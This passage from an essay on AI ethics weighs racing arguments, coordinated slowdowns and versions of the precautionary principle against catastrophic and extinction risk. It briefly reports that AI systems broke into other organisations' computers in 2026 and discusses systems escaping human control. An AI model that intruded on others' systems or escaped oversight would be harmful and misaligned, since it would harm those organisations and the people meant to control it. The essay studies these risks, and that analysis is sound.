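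Building a system that might kill everyone is more like the killing than the delivery, at least if Steigleder is right that imposing a catastrophic risk requires a special reason, such as protecting people from something worse. So the company can't justify building the system by saying that someone else would build it anyway. It has to show that it would be safer than the others and that its taking part makes everyone safer.

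### One more company in the race

George would take a job that would otherwise go to the zealot. A new AI company doesn't take another company's place, so it adds to the number of companies that might make a fatal mistake.

Rendall and colleagues describe a problem called the unilateralist's curse. If several developers disagree about whether a system is safe, the least cautious one can determine what happens. Suppose four laboratories are each deciding whether to release a dangerous system, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. A fifth, more careful laboratory has a 5 percent chance.

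| Situation | Chance that at least one laboratory releases the system |
|---|---|
| The original four | 34% |
| The careful laboratory replaces one of the four | 31% |
| It joins the four | 38% |
| It joins, and the others' chance of error falls to 8% | 32% |
| It joins, and the others' chance of error rises to 12% | 43% |

Joining therefore makes things worse unless the newcomer makes the others more careful. A small change is enough. In this example, the newcomer would offset the risk it adds by reducing the others' chance of error from 10 percent to about 8.8 percent. This is the best argument for Anthropic, whose leaders say they have tried to create a "race to the top" in which AI companies compete on safety. A careful company could have that effect, but it could also make its rivals hurry, and the argument depends on which effect is stronger.

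Hurrying could increase the expected number of deaths. Suppose that rivals would launch a dangerous system in six years without the newcomer, but in five with the added competition. If the risk is 50 percent today and falls by 5 percent a year, launching a year early raises it from 36.8 to 38.7 percent. That adds about 155 million expected deaths, though Bostrom would point out that people also die during the wait.

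We can't rerun history without Anthropic or xAI to measure how they affected their rivals. But *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that advances in AI have come partly from competition to build more powerful models. An entrant that counts its good influence on its rivals should also count the competition it adds.

### Whether the careful company stays careful

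Competition may make a company less safe, even if it starts out safer than its rivals. Rendall and colleagues argue that human-level AI is quicker and easier to develop without regard for safety, and that a race takes time and money away from safety research. A company that cares about safety therefore has to choose between falling behind and becoming more like the companies it distrusts.

The usual answer is that a company or country should first get ahead and then spend some of its lead on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument for the United States in 2024. He thought a healthy lead would let the country do extra safety work during an intelligence explosion and negotiate an international agreement from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that China might attack before the United States had won, and that an American government might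 not care much about safety once it had the lead. They add that an American monopoly could help a dictator at home.

Anthropic's policy shows how hard it is to decide when to use a lead to slow down. The company had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reason for the change is that a careful company that stops while careless ones continue will soon fall behind them.

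But this means the company's willingness to pause depends on where it stands in the race. If two companies with such a policy are level, neither has a significant lead, so neither would have to pause, even though companies are most likely to cut corners when competition is close. The policy weakens the claim that the world should want Anthropic at the frontier because it would stop when the danger became too great. Anthropic may still be safer than its rivals, for example because it tests its models better or publishes more.

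### Racing between countries

When American companies say that someone else will do it, they often mean China. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI to shape its rules, and says that they have a substantial lead in computing power. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire human-level AI. Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins.

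Rendall and colleagues accept that a race could happen but doubt that it has started. China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence. Neither country has adopted the secrecy or technology controls expected in a nuclear arms race, and the United States has even allowed Nvidia to sell some highly capable chips to China. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks that people associated with the United States have constructed and promoted almost all of the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an interest in exaggerating the threat.

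This evidence is useful but not conclusive, since a secret programme might look much the same from outside. China and the United States also aren't the only possible competitors. A 2020 survey found 72 projects in 37 countries aimed at artificial general intelligence, and some of the people running them dismissed safety concerns. But few of those projects could have afforded the computing power that the leading companies now use, so they are weak evidence that someone else would soon take a leading company's place.

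If China is not racing, American talk of a race could prompt it to start. Rendall and colleagues think a race could lead to American defeat, war between the rivals, or everyone losing control of the technology. Someone who thinks that losing to China would be the worst outcome may accept a large risk of losing control, as some people in the Cold War preferred a risk of nuclear war to defeat. But, as Häggström says, China's leaders are probably no keener than America's to destroy the world. Neither government gains anything if the other builds a system that nobody can control, so even rivals have a reason to share safety techniques. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

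### Slowing down if the others do

By the summer of 2026, many employees of AI companies said they wanted the option of slowing down. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in July, eventually gathered 1,386 signatures from employees of leading AI companies. It says each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing AI research.

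The open letter doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thinks this wording helped attract so many signatures, because people could agree that they might need the ability to slow down without agreeing to use it. According to early counts he reproduces, about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google's signed it. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that it understated the danger. He said the authorities would close a bridge at once if engineers gave comparable odds that it would collapse.

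Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. Whether this is right depends on how much a company would gain by racing alone. Suppose two companies each rate the possible outcomes out of 10. Each gets 7 if both slow down and 3 if both race. If only one slows down, it gets 1.

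In a prisoner's dilemma, the company that races alone gets more than 7, say 9, so each company will race even if it knows the other will slow down. But suppose racing alone is worth only 5, because the winner may lose control of what it has built. Each company would then rather slow down if the other does. With these numbers, it should slow down if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because the players mainly need assurance about each other.

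The events of September look more like an assurance game. Amodei's essay proposed three steps: outside evaluators would work inside each AI company with access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian countries. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators but made the limits on speed depend on others. Amodei wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about dangerous models from the weak ones they had. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

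*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Altman promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right, but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

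A company gives up very little by endorsing a slower pace, and a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also like its rivals to believe it was about to slow down. The promise to admit evaluators is better evidence, because evaluators can see whether a company keeps its word. The promise also suggests that one company's example can affect another's behaviour, which a company relying on premise 2 has to deny.

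Governments were less willing. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's development. On 29 September six companies signed a White House accord, but its commitments are voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). In December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by the end of January (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). None of these measures limits how fast the companies may develop AI.

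At the end of November, Anthropic slowed down a little by itself. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that it postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards, and that Amodei called for legislation, saying voluntary measures were not enough. On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. Anthropic's delay shows that competition leaves a company some choice about its speed, even just after it has sold shares to the public. It doesn't show that a company could stop for years, since six weeks is short and smaller experiments continued.

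### Stopping alone and seeking an agreement

If a company is right that its rivals would carry on without it and the world would be no safer, it may have no duty to stop alone, at least not because of the good that stopping would do. But it would still have a duty to seek an agreement under which everyone stops or slows down. What its rivals would otherwise do doesn't excuse it from that duty, because an agreement is meant to change what they do. Häggström compares companies that use the argument while following their commercial interests to players who always defect in a prisoner's dilemma. He points out that explaining a choice doesn't automatically excuse it, and a company that makes no effort to change the game has only explained why it keeps defecting.

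Seeking an agreement involves more than saying that one would be good. A company that says "we will slow down if the others do" should say which others, by how much, and what evidence would satisfy it. Otherwise two companies could each spend years waiting for the other to slow down. A company seeking an agreement should also let outsiders check its own conduct and avoid lobbying against the rules it says it wants.

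Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law, which stops competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, might prevent companies from coordinating a pause. Amodei wants governments to help with this, while Altman has said companies don't need to wait for an exemption or a new law to start making their work safer. A company can still ask legislators for limits that would bind all its competitors, without making a private agreement with any of them.

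Karpf's objection is about who would decide how fast development goes. He points out that when Amodei proposed a slowdown, Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown agreed at that point could protect its lead. This is a good reason for a public authority to write the rules, though it doesn't show that Amodei was insincere or that a slowdown would be a bad idea. The companies should accept rules that go against their interests, even if they lose their lead as a result.

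A company can still have a duty to stop even if its rivals don't. If it adds too much risk even after subtracting what its rivals would do anyway, it can't justify continuing by pointing to them. Stopping alone is also more likely to matter if few competitors could do the same work, or if others might stop too. A company that leads the field and has rare expertise can't easily claim to be both uniquely qualified to build superintelligence safely and entirely replaceable.

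The engineer with the coding assistant has less influence, but she still has some. If she resigned, her company would probably fill her post, perhaps with someone who worried less about the product. She might reasonably stay, as George might reasonably have taken the job. But if she stays because she is more careful than her replacement would be, she has to act on that care. She can argue for limits on the product, refuse work that she thinks is reckless and sign a letter like *Pacing the Frontier*, all of which are much smaller sacrifices than resigning. If she never does any of this because she is afraid of losing her job, she is acting as her replacement would have.

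## The precautionary principle

When a company asks its rivals to slow down, the usual answer to anyone who wants proof of the danger first is the precautionary principle. This is a family of rules for activities that might cause serious harm, though nobody can yet show that they will. The name translates the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*, a term from the 1970s, when West German lawmakers acted without conclusive evidence to restrict substances they suspected of damaging forests. The rules vary so much that two people who both call themselves precautionary can disagree about whether the engineer may release her coding assistant.

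### Three versions

Governments agreed on a weak version of the principle at a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Under this version, they may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. This removes one excuse for doing nothing, but a government could accept it and still decide that a particular measure costs too much.

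The United Nations had adopted a much stronger version ten years earlier in its World Charter for Nature, under which people should not proceed with an activity until they fully understand its potential adverse effects. This version would have prohibited the first railways, and it would prohibit building a system more intelligent than people, because nobody fully understands what such a system would do.

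Other versions shift the burden of proof from the public to whoever proposes an activity. In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, and concluded that the proponent should have to show that the activity is safe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* calls it a misconception that this requires absolute certainty, since the proponent only has to meet some agreed standard. The rule also gives companies a reason to look for evidence, which they might prefer not to do if they could continue until someone else proved harm.

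How strict the rule is depends on the standard. Suppose regulators adopted Price's ceiling of one in 10 million and a company had only test results to rely on. To be 95 percent confident that the risk was below the ceiling, the company would need about 30 million trials without a failure, in conditions that resemble real use. With a standard that strict, shifting the burden of proof would amount to a ban, at least until researchers understand these systems well enough to rely on more than testing.

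### Damage, knowledge and remedy

The philosopher Neil Manson noticed that most versions of the principle share a structure. If an activity might cause a certain kind of damage, and we know a certain amount about the link between them, we should apply a certain remedy.

| Version | Damage | Knowledge | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (Rio) | Serious or irreversible | Less than full scientific certainty | Do not use the uncertainty to postpone cost-effective measures |
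| Strong (World Charter) | Any potential adverse effect | Less than full understanding | Do not proceed |
| Burden-shifting (Wingspread) | Harm to health or the environment | Causes not fully established | Take precautions, and make the proponent prove safety |

People who argue about the precautionary principle have often had different harms, evidence and remedies in mind. Someone worried about a singularity may be thinking of extinction, a scientifically plausible mechanism and an international halt. The engineer's manager may be thinking of software faults, test results and a two-week delay.

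Some combinations are self-defeating. Manson considered a version in which the mere possibility of a catastrophe is enough to require the remedy. He objected that it is always possible for the remedy to lead to a catastrophe too. A halt to research, for example, might put out of work someone who would have prevented a pandemic. The reasoning that rules out the research would therefore also rule out the halt.

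### Priority for the bad forecast

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that technology had extended the effects of human action so far that ethics had to cover whether humanity would continue at all. His "heuristic of fear" gives pessimistic forecasts more weight than optimistic ones under uncertainty. If one competent forecaster expects AI to end poverty and another expects it to end humanity, Jonas would have us act on the second forecast, even if both seem equally convincing.

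Critics reply that people who always discount good news will form false beliefs, and that this will eventually do more harm than good. Jonas's defenders can answer that people can act on a warning without believing it. A hotel manager who hears the fire alarm clears the building without believing that it is on fire, since most alarms are false. Similarly, toxicologists take a dose that seems acceptable in animals and divide it, usually by 100, to set an acceptable dose for people. They do this to allow for what they don't know, not because they believe that people are a hundred times more sensitive than rats.

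Understood this way, Jonas's rule is quite reasonable, and it suits a regulator better than a scientist trying to find out how likely an intelligence explosion is. However, it gives no guidance when there are bad forecasts on both sides. Good, for example, wanted an ultraintelligent machine because he forecast a bad outcome if one was not built.

### The least bad worst case

Decision theorists have a more exact rule called maximin, which selects the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The figures below are the life expectancies from Bostrom's simplest model.

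| | If people could control it | If it would kill everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Continue research | 1,400 years | 0 years |
| Halt research | 40 years | 40 years |

The worst outcome of continuing is 0 years and the worst outcome of halting is 40, so someone who follows maximin will halt. She only needs to rank the outcomes, without knowing their probabilities. But she would also halt if the chance of disaster were one in a billion, which is why few people accept maximin as a general rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with a choice between an option that yields 7 or 6 and another that yields 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first, even if there is a 99 percent chance that the choice is between 7 and 15.

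Some economists prefer minimax regret, which compares each outcome with the best that another choice would have achieved in the same circumstances. In the table, someone who continues can lose at most 40 years by choosing wrongly, while someone who halts can lose 1,360, so this rule favours continuing. If we also counted the generations who would never exist, the loss from continuing could be far larger, and the answer would change. Different writers have proposed maximin and minimax regret as the correct reading of the precautionary principle, but Steel points out in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that the principle can't be identical to two rules that contradict each other.

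### Gardiner's conditions

In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends maximin only where four conditions hold. He adapts them from John Rawls:

1. There are no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable possible outcomes.
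4. The threats are realistic.

Most people on both sides could accept that nobody has reliable probabilities for a singularity. Those who dispute this think a careful person can always form an estimate and should use it. But Gardiner requires only that the probabilities be very insecure, and estimates that range from "extremely unlikely" to 25 percent meet that condition.

Enthusiasts dispute the condition about gains. If superintelligence could cure ageing, the gains above the guaranteed minimum would be enormous, and Bostrom would say that people who die while they wait care about them a great deal. The economist Jonathan Aldred instead takes the condition to hold if some outcomes are so bad that no possible gain could outweigh them. Many people feel this way about extinction, but someone who is dying anyway may not.

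Nobody in this debate defends extinction as acceptable, but they disagree about whether halting guarantees anything better. If Good was right that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, halting also ends in extinction, and maximin gives no reason to prefer it. If one country halts and another continues, the first country's citizens give up the benefits and still face the risk of extinction.

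Sceptics such as Thorstad and Richards and colleagues mainly dispute whether the threat is realistic. They have to make a strong claim to show that it isn't, because a threat can be realistic without being likely. The bioethicist David Resnik, for example, asks whether there are scientific arguments for taking a threat seriously, such as precedents, analogies and coherence with what we already know. Loss of control probably passes that test, since even Richards and colleagues allow that extinction is possible. A sceptic who thinks AI will never be powerful enough to threaten anyone also has less reason to expect it to cure ageing, so rejecting the fourth condition on these grounds makes the second easier to satisfy.

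The second condition is therefore the main obstacle to using maximin to justify a permanent halt. A one-year delay would satisfy it more easily, since most of the benefits would still arrive. But such a delay guarantees very little, because the danger may be just as great when it ends. Precautions that sacrifice fewer benefits are also less likely to secure the minimum that Gardiner's argument needs.

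Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions only pick out easy cases. Nearly any sensible rule will favour a precaution that has almost no drawbacks and is certain to prevent a catastrophe, so agreement in these cases tells us little about which rule to follow when precautions have serious drawbacks. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) denies that Gardiner has found a core and offers a handful of precautionary practices from navigation that it claims fit our intuitions better. Both criticisms seem right about AI, where hardly anyone disagrees about precautions that have no drawbacks and are certain to work.

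### More weight, but not all of it

People who find maximin too extreme can give bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring the good ones. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, describes a cautious person who weights the best outcome by the square of its probability, so a 10 percent chance of success gets a weight of only 1 percent. She thinks many attitudes to risk are reasonable, but that when we choose for people whose attitudes we don't know, we should presume they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. By this rule, an AI company should presume the same of the eight billion people it chooses for, since it doesn't know their attitudes.

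If we apply this to Bostrom's table, with x as the chance of killing everyone, the cautious person launches only when

(1 − x)² × 1,400 > 40,

which means when x is below about 83 percent. The limit without the extra caution was 97 percent. To bring it down to 1 percent, she would have to raise the probability of success to roughly the 350th power instead of squaring it, which no reasonable person would do. So if an 83 percent risk seems appalling, the fault probably lies in what the model counts, such as leaving out later generations, rather than in its attitude to risk.

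*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that risk aversion supports the precautionary principle better than ambiguity aversion, the dislike of not knowing the odds. This seems right, because a risk of extinction would be no more acceptable if we knew it was exactly 10 percent.

### Whether halting is precautionary too

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, the principle's best-known critic, argues in *Precautions & nature* that its strongest forms are incoherent. These forms require regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. But regulation can create such risks too. Halting AI research might delay cures, leave the field to a less careful country or deprive people of help against the next pandemic. The strong principle therefore forbids both continuing and halting, so a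 government cannot use it to choose between them. Weaker forms avoid this problem, but Sunstein thinks they are trivial because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions.

Some people may not accept the weak version in practice. Historians of regulation have found many cases, including asbestos, in which authorities let a dangerous practice continue because nobody had yet proved that it caused harm. A developer violates the weak version if she says she will take the risk of extinction seriously only once someone has demonstrated it.

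The charge of incoherence is harder to answer. One suggestion is to ignore risks that fall below some standard of evidence. Steel replies that the contradiction returns whenever the harms of the precaution also meet the standard. A second suggestion is to consider only the danger that a precaution is meant to prevent. That would let a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics to prevent an infection ignore the risk of resistant bacteria, which she plainly should consider. A third suggestion is that the duty not to cause harm is stronger than the duty to do good. Steel objects that a government acts when it imposes a regulation, so it causes any harm the regulation does. This objection is weaker when a company stops its own research. If cures arrive later because the company stopped, it has failed to provide a benefit, which most people consider less serious than causing a death.

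Steel's own answer has three parts. He begins with a rule about rules, which is that we should avoid any way of making decisions that lets scientific uncertainty paralyse us in the face of a serious threat. Next come a harm condition, a knowledge condition and a recommended precaution, much as in Manson's scheme, which we adjust to the case. The adjustments must be proportional, and Steel gives this familiar word two definite requirements:

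- Consistency: the version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it.
- Efficiency: among the precautions that pass this test, we should prefer the less costly.

Suppose the harm is human extinction. If a bare possibility counts as enough knowledge, the principle rules out both AI research and a halt to it, so that version fails. We therefore tighten the knowledge condition, but only enough to make the principle consistent. Suppose we now require a scientifically plausible way in which the activity itself could lead to extinction. AI researchers have described several for superintelligence. It is much harder to describe one for a five-year halt, though easier for a permanent ban, since over many centuries people might face some danger that only a superintelligence could avert.

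Bombing a rival country's data centres would fail the test, because it could plausibly start a nuclear war. Steel makes a similar point about the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. The principle can't justify a preemptive war if no version of it can consistently recommend one.

Efficiency then counts against a halt if a less burdensome measure would protect people equally well. The engineer's company might withhold the new assistant from AI researchers until it has measured how much the assistant speeds up their work. If this would address the company's contribution to the danger, it is a better precaution than shutting the company down. Steel adds that the search for the least burdensome precaution must not become another excuse for delay.

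This is a convincing answer to Sunstein, but it leaves a lot to judgement, because people who disagree about how plausible a danger is will also disagree about which precautions are consistent. They at least have to apply the same standard of evidence to the dangers of halting as to the dangers of continuing.

### Peterson's proof

Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, argues that the principle also conflicts with other requirements of rational choice. His theorem uses four axioms, in which a "fatal" outcome is any outcome bad enough to call for precaution:

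1. Precaution: if one act is sufficiently more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, the agent should prefer the other, provided that the two fatal outcomes are equally bad and not negligibly unlikely.
2. Archimedes: if a good outcome becomes less likely and a merely acceptable one becomes more likely, some reduction in the likelihood of a fatal outcome would exactly make up for it.
3. Dominance: if one act turns out at least as well as another whatever the world is like, the agent does not prefer the other.
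4. Total order: the agent can rank all acts consistently, so that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.

Peterson proves that no one can satisfy all four axioms, mainly because the first two conflict. Suppose a fast research programme has a 60 percent chance of curing ageing, a 30 percent chance of improving ordinary medicine and a 10 percent chance of extinction, while a careful programme has chances of 30, 65 and 5 percent. (Peterson needs only comparisons of likelihood, but numbers make the conflict easier to see.) Suppose also that halving the chance of extinction exactly makes up for the smaller chance of curing ageing. The two programmes are then equally good by the Archimedes axiom, but the careful one is better by the precaution axiom.

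A defender of precaution faced with this choice will probably give up the Archimedean axiom. Boyer-Kassem (2017) argues in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* that she should, because the principle exists for outcomes so bad that ordinary benefits can't compensate for them. He also objects that Peterson's axioms require a list of the possible outcomes, while many writers think precaution matters most when we can't list them. The people who first released chlorofluorocarbons, for example, didn't foresee a hole in the ozone layer. This objection applies rather well to a singularity, at least if Vinge was right that we can't predict what follows it.

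But Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, shows that the conflict survives much weaker assumptions. He drops dominance and total order and allows that some outcomes cannot be compared. He replaces the Archimedes condition with the assumption that, in at least one pair of options with the same possible outcomes, the option with the higher chance of catastrophe is still an acceptable choice. To avoid the conflict, a defender of precaution must reject the riskier option in every such pair, even when it is a slightly more dangerous route to a vaccine that would save a million people.

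A defender might try to allow small trades. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson 2018) considers two ways to do this. It proves that if she ignores small differences in catastrophic risk, her preferences can be circular, given some weak assumptions. If she instead ignores any risk below a threshold, she avoids the circularity but can no longer assess each policy or product by itself. She has to consider together every policy she will ever adopt, which nobody can do. The company that divided one risky release into twenty updates was exploiting this weakness.

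These results show that nobody can both give precaution strict priority and weigh it against other goods. They do not affect the weak version, which is not a rule for choosing between acts. Stefánsson adds that they don't cover complete ignorance, in which we can't even say which outcomes are more likely, though he thinks we are almost never that ignorant.

Stewart suggests first weighing costs against benefits and keeping every option that comes out best on at least one reasonable set of probabilities and values, then using the precautionary principle to choose among the options that remain. Suppose that reasonable estimates of the risk from superintelligence run from 0.1 to 25 percent. If we count only the years that living people would gain in Bostrom's table, launching beats never launching on every estimate, so only one option remains and the precautionary principle isn't needed. If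 it is also reasonable to count later generations, never launching comes out best on some estimates, so both options remain and the principle favours never launching. Uncertainty about values can therefore matter as much as uncertainty about the risk.

### The freedom to innovate

Max More, a transhumanist philosopher, proposed the proactionary principle as a rival, starting from the value of people's freedom to innovate. It holds that before restricting a technology, we should judge its risks by the available science rather than popular perception, count the opportunities that would be lost, and keep the restriction proportionate to the likely harm. The burden of proof falls on whoever wants the restriction. More argues that nobody understood the most useful inventions very well when they first appeared, so a society that demanded proof of safety would have had few of them.

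People do tend to overlook what they lose when an invention is never made, as More argues. But trial and error made cars safer only because most people survived the errors. His principle also requires restrictions to match the size and probability of the harm, so it would allow severe ones if extinction were even moderately likely. He and the Wingspread group differ mostly over what to do when the evidence is unclear. A sensible compromise is to divide the burden of proof. People who want a restriction must provide some evidence of serious danger, and the company must then provide evidence of safety, because it has the models and the test results.

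### Keeping options open

Another argument for caution doesn't require anyone to be especially afraid of bad outcomes. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that an option we can reverse has extra value if we are uncertain now and expect to learn more later. For example, a government can't put back a rainforest it has cut down, so leaving the forest standing for another year keeps both options open.

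Suppose releasing a safe system has a value of 100, releasing a dangerous one has a value of −1,000, and there is a 5 percent chance that the system is dangerous. Releasing it now is worth 45 on average (95 minus 50), which is better than never releasing it. Now suppose a year's research would reveal whether the system is dangerous, and a year's delay would reduce the value of a safe release to 90. Waiting is then worth 85.5, because the company will release the system only if it is safe. If the research would detect only half of dangerous systems, waiting is still worth 60.5. If it would reveal nothing, waiting is worth 35.5, and the company should release the system now.

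Irreversibility alone does not justify a delay, because a delay helps only if somebody uses the time to learn something. A company that pauses its safety research along with its training runs gains nothing.

Delay can also have irreversible effects. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a century or more, so a government that puts off cutting emissions loses options. Someone who dies during a pause in AI research has no options left. But a society can usually reverse a decision to pause, while it may not be able to regain control of its machines after losing it. The argument therefore favours waiting for as long as people are learning quickly, at least for humanity as a whole, if not for each person.

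### Horseshoe crabs and general intelligence

These arguments assume that general intelligence is worth having if we can control it. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) questions this. He points out that *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, while horseshoe crabs have lasted roughly 1,500 times as long without being clever. When an asteroid helped to wipe out about three-quarters of all species 66 million years ago, small size, a varied diet and living in burrows or water helped animals survive, rather than intelligence. Humans have already invented several ways to exterminate themselves.

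Klotz concludes that the long-run value of general intelligence is an open question. He suspects that the danger lies in general intelligence itself, because any ability to change the world on a large scale can exceed the ability to predict the results. If so, even a machine that shared our aims would be dangerous. He argues that the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on those who want to build artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's), but does not require a ban. He describes wording like Rio's as the principle's strongest form, although it is usually considered the weak one and doesn't specify who must prove what. His conclusion about the burden of proof is closer to Wingspread's.

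The evolutionary evidence is weaker than it looks. Horseshoe crabs are a group of related species, and comparing the age of a whole group with that of one species is unfair. Mammals as a group also survived the asteroid. Klotz admits that we notice the ancient lineages that happened to last and overlook the simple creatures that died out. He also cites a finding that mammals with larger brains are at greater risk of extinction, but this is because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters, neither of which applies to software.

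The step from evolution to ethics is weaker still. Klotz accepts that we can't infer what people ought to do from what has helped species to survive. He says he is attacking only a factual premise of the case for building general intelligence, that intelligence is obviously valuable. But most people who want such machines want them to cure cancer within their lifetimes, which they could do even if intelligence doesn't help a species to last for 400 million years. Klotz replies that the hope of solving human problems is itself a claim about survival. That is true of preventing a pandemic, but not of most of what people want from AI.

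He is more persuasive when he argues that people have found ways to destroy themselves faster than ways to prevent it. He says the most compelling objection to his view is that intelligence could prevent extinction, since an intelligent species might deflect an asteroid and horseshoe crabs never will. He replies that no intelligent species has yet shown that it can save itself. That is fair, but we have only one such species to study, so it is not much evidence either way. Someone who wants to shift the burden of proof to AI companies would do better to begin with what the companies' own systems did in the summer of 2026.

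## What precaution has asked of researchers

After their systems broke into other organisations' computers in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their research. Whether researchers have a duty to do that is a much older question, which physicists argued about fiercely after building the atomic bomb.

### Bridgman's exemption

Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who had just won a Nobel Prize, argued in 1947 that society should not hold scientists responsible for how people use their discoveries. He thought understanding nature takes everything a person has, so a scientist can't accept limits on his tools or subject. Jalloh (2024), in *Bridgman and the Normative Independence of Science*, quotes his remark about the atomic bomb: "If anybody should feel guilty, it's God. He put the facts there."

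The philosopher Heather Douglas finds two arguments in Bridgman. The strong one is that knowledge is worth more than anything else, so no harm could justify restricting the search for it. The weak one is that knowledge is merely very valuable, and that scientists who had to worry about consequences would produce too little of it.

Douglas (2003), in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, rejects the strong argument on the grounds that nobody believes it. Giving chemicals to children under controlled conditions might be the best way to learn what the chemicals do, but no parent would agree to it. She answers the weak argument by contrasting scientists with defence lawyers. A lawyer may keep quiet about a client's past crimes, which the rest of us would have to report, but only because the police and the prosecutor have the job of uncovering them. Nobody has a similar job in science. To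 create one, a society would have to put overseers in every laboratory, keep them informed at every stage and let them overrule the scientists. Scientists would then lose the freedom that Bridgman wanted to protect.

Douglas holds that scientists are responsible for recklessness and negligence, like anyone else. She adds that it may be easier to judge what a scientist should have foreseen than to judge this for most other people, because scientists spend so much time discussing the implications of one another's work. She expects that the vast majority of research should continue, though some of it more slowly.

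Jalloh defends Bridgman by narrowing his claim to the view that only scientific values should count within science. A physicist's desire for peace should not affect whether she accepts a measurement. But as a citizen, she may still decide to use her science for some other project or to keep it out of one. Bridgman used his for the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, by measuring how plutonium behaves under pressure.

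This view is more attractive than the one Douglas criticizes, but it exempts scientists from much less. It would protect the engineer's judgement about whether her coding assistant finds errors, but it would not settle whether she may sell it to AI researchers.

### Relinquishment and the Collingridge dilemma

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, went much further than Douglas. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a *Wired* article from April 2000, he argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He thought a small group might one day build something worse than a nuclear bomb with knowledge and ordinary equipment, without the rare materials and government budget that a bomb requires. He proposed that people give up some of this research altogether and that scientists take an oath like a doctor's.

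Joy's job was much like the engineer's. He worked on making software more reliable, and wrote that he had always believed this made the world safer. He added that he would be morally obliged to stop if he came to believe the opposite, and that he could imagine that day coming.

Kurzweil objected that Joy's proposal would mean telling millions of people with cancer that we were cancelling treatments that might save them. That is a good objection to giving up all bioengineering, but Joy could reply that a society can give up one line of research and keep the rest. The legal scholar John McGinnis thought that relinquishing AI would fail because AI has so many uses and is so easy to hide that nobody could verify a ban. He expected the oath to fail too, since scientists need money, face pressure from governments and often can't tell which work will lead to harm.

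In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what it will do. By the time they know, so many other things depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

When the company releases its coding assistant, for example, it can only guess how much the product will speed up AI research. Two years later it could measure the effect, but by then its customers may have reorganised their work around the product and dismissed the people who could work without it.

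Collingridge's remedy was to keep technologies flexible and proceed in small steps, so that people learn quickly and mistakes do little harm. The engineer could follow this advice by releasing the assistant to fifty customers first, on terms that let the company withdraw it. The advice is much less useful for a system that might escape human control the first time something goes wrong.

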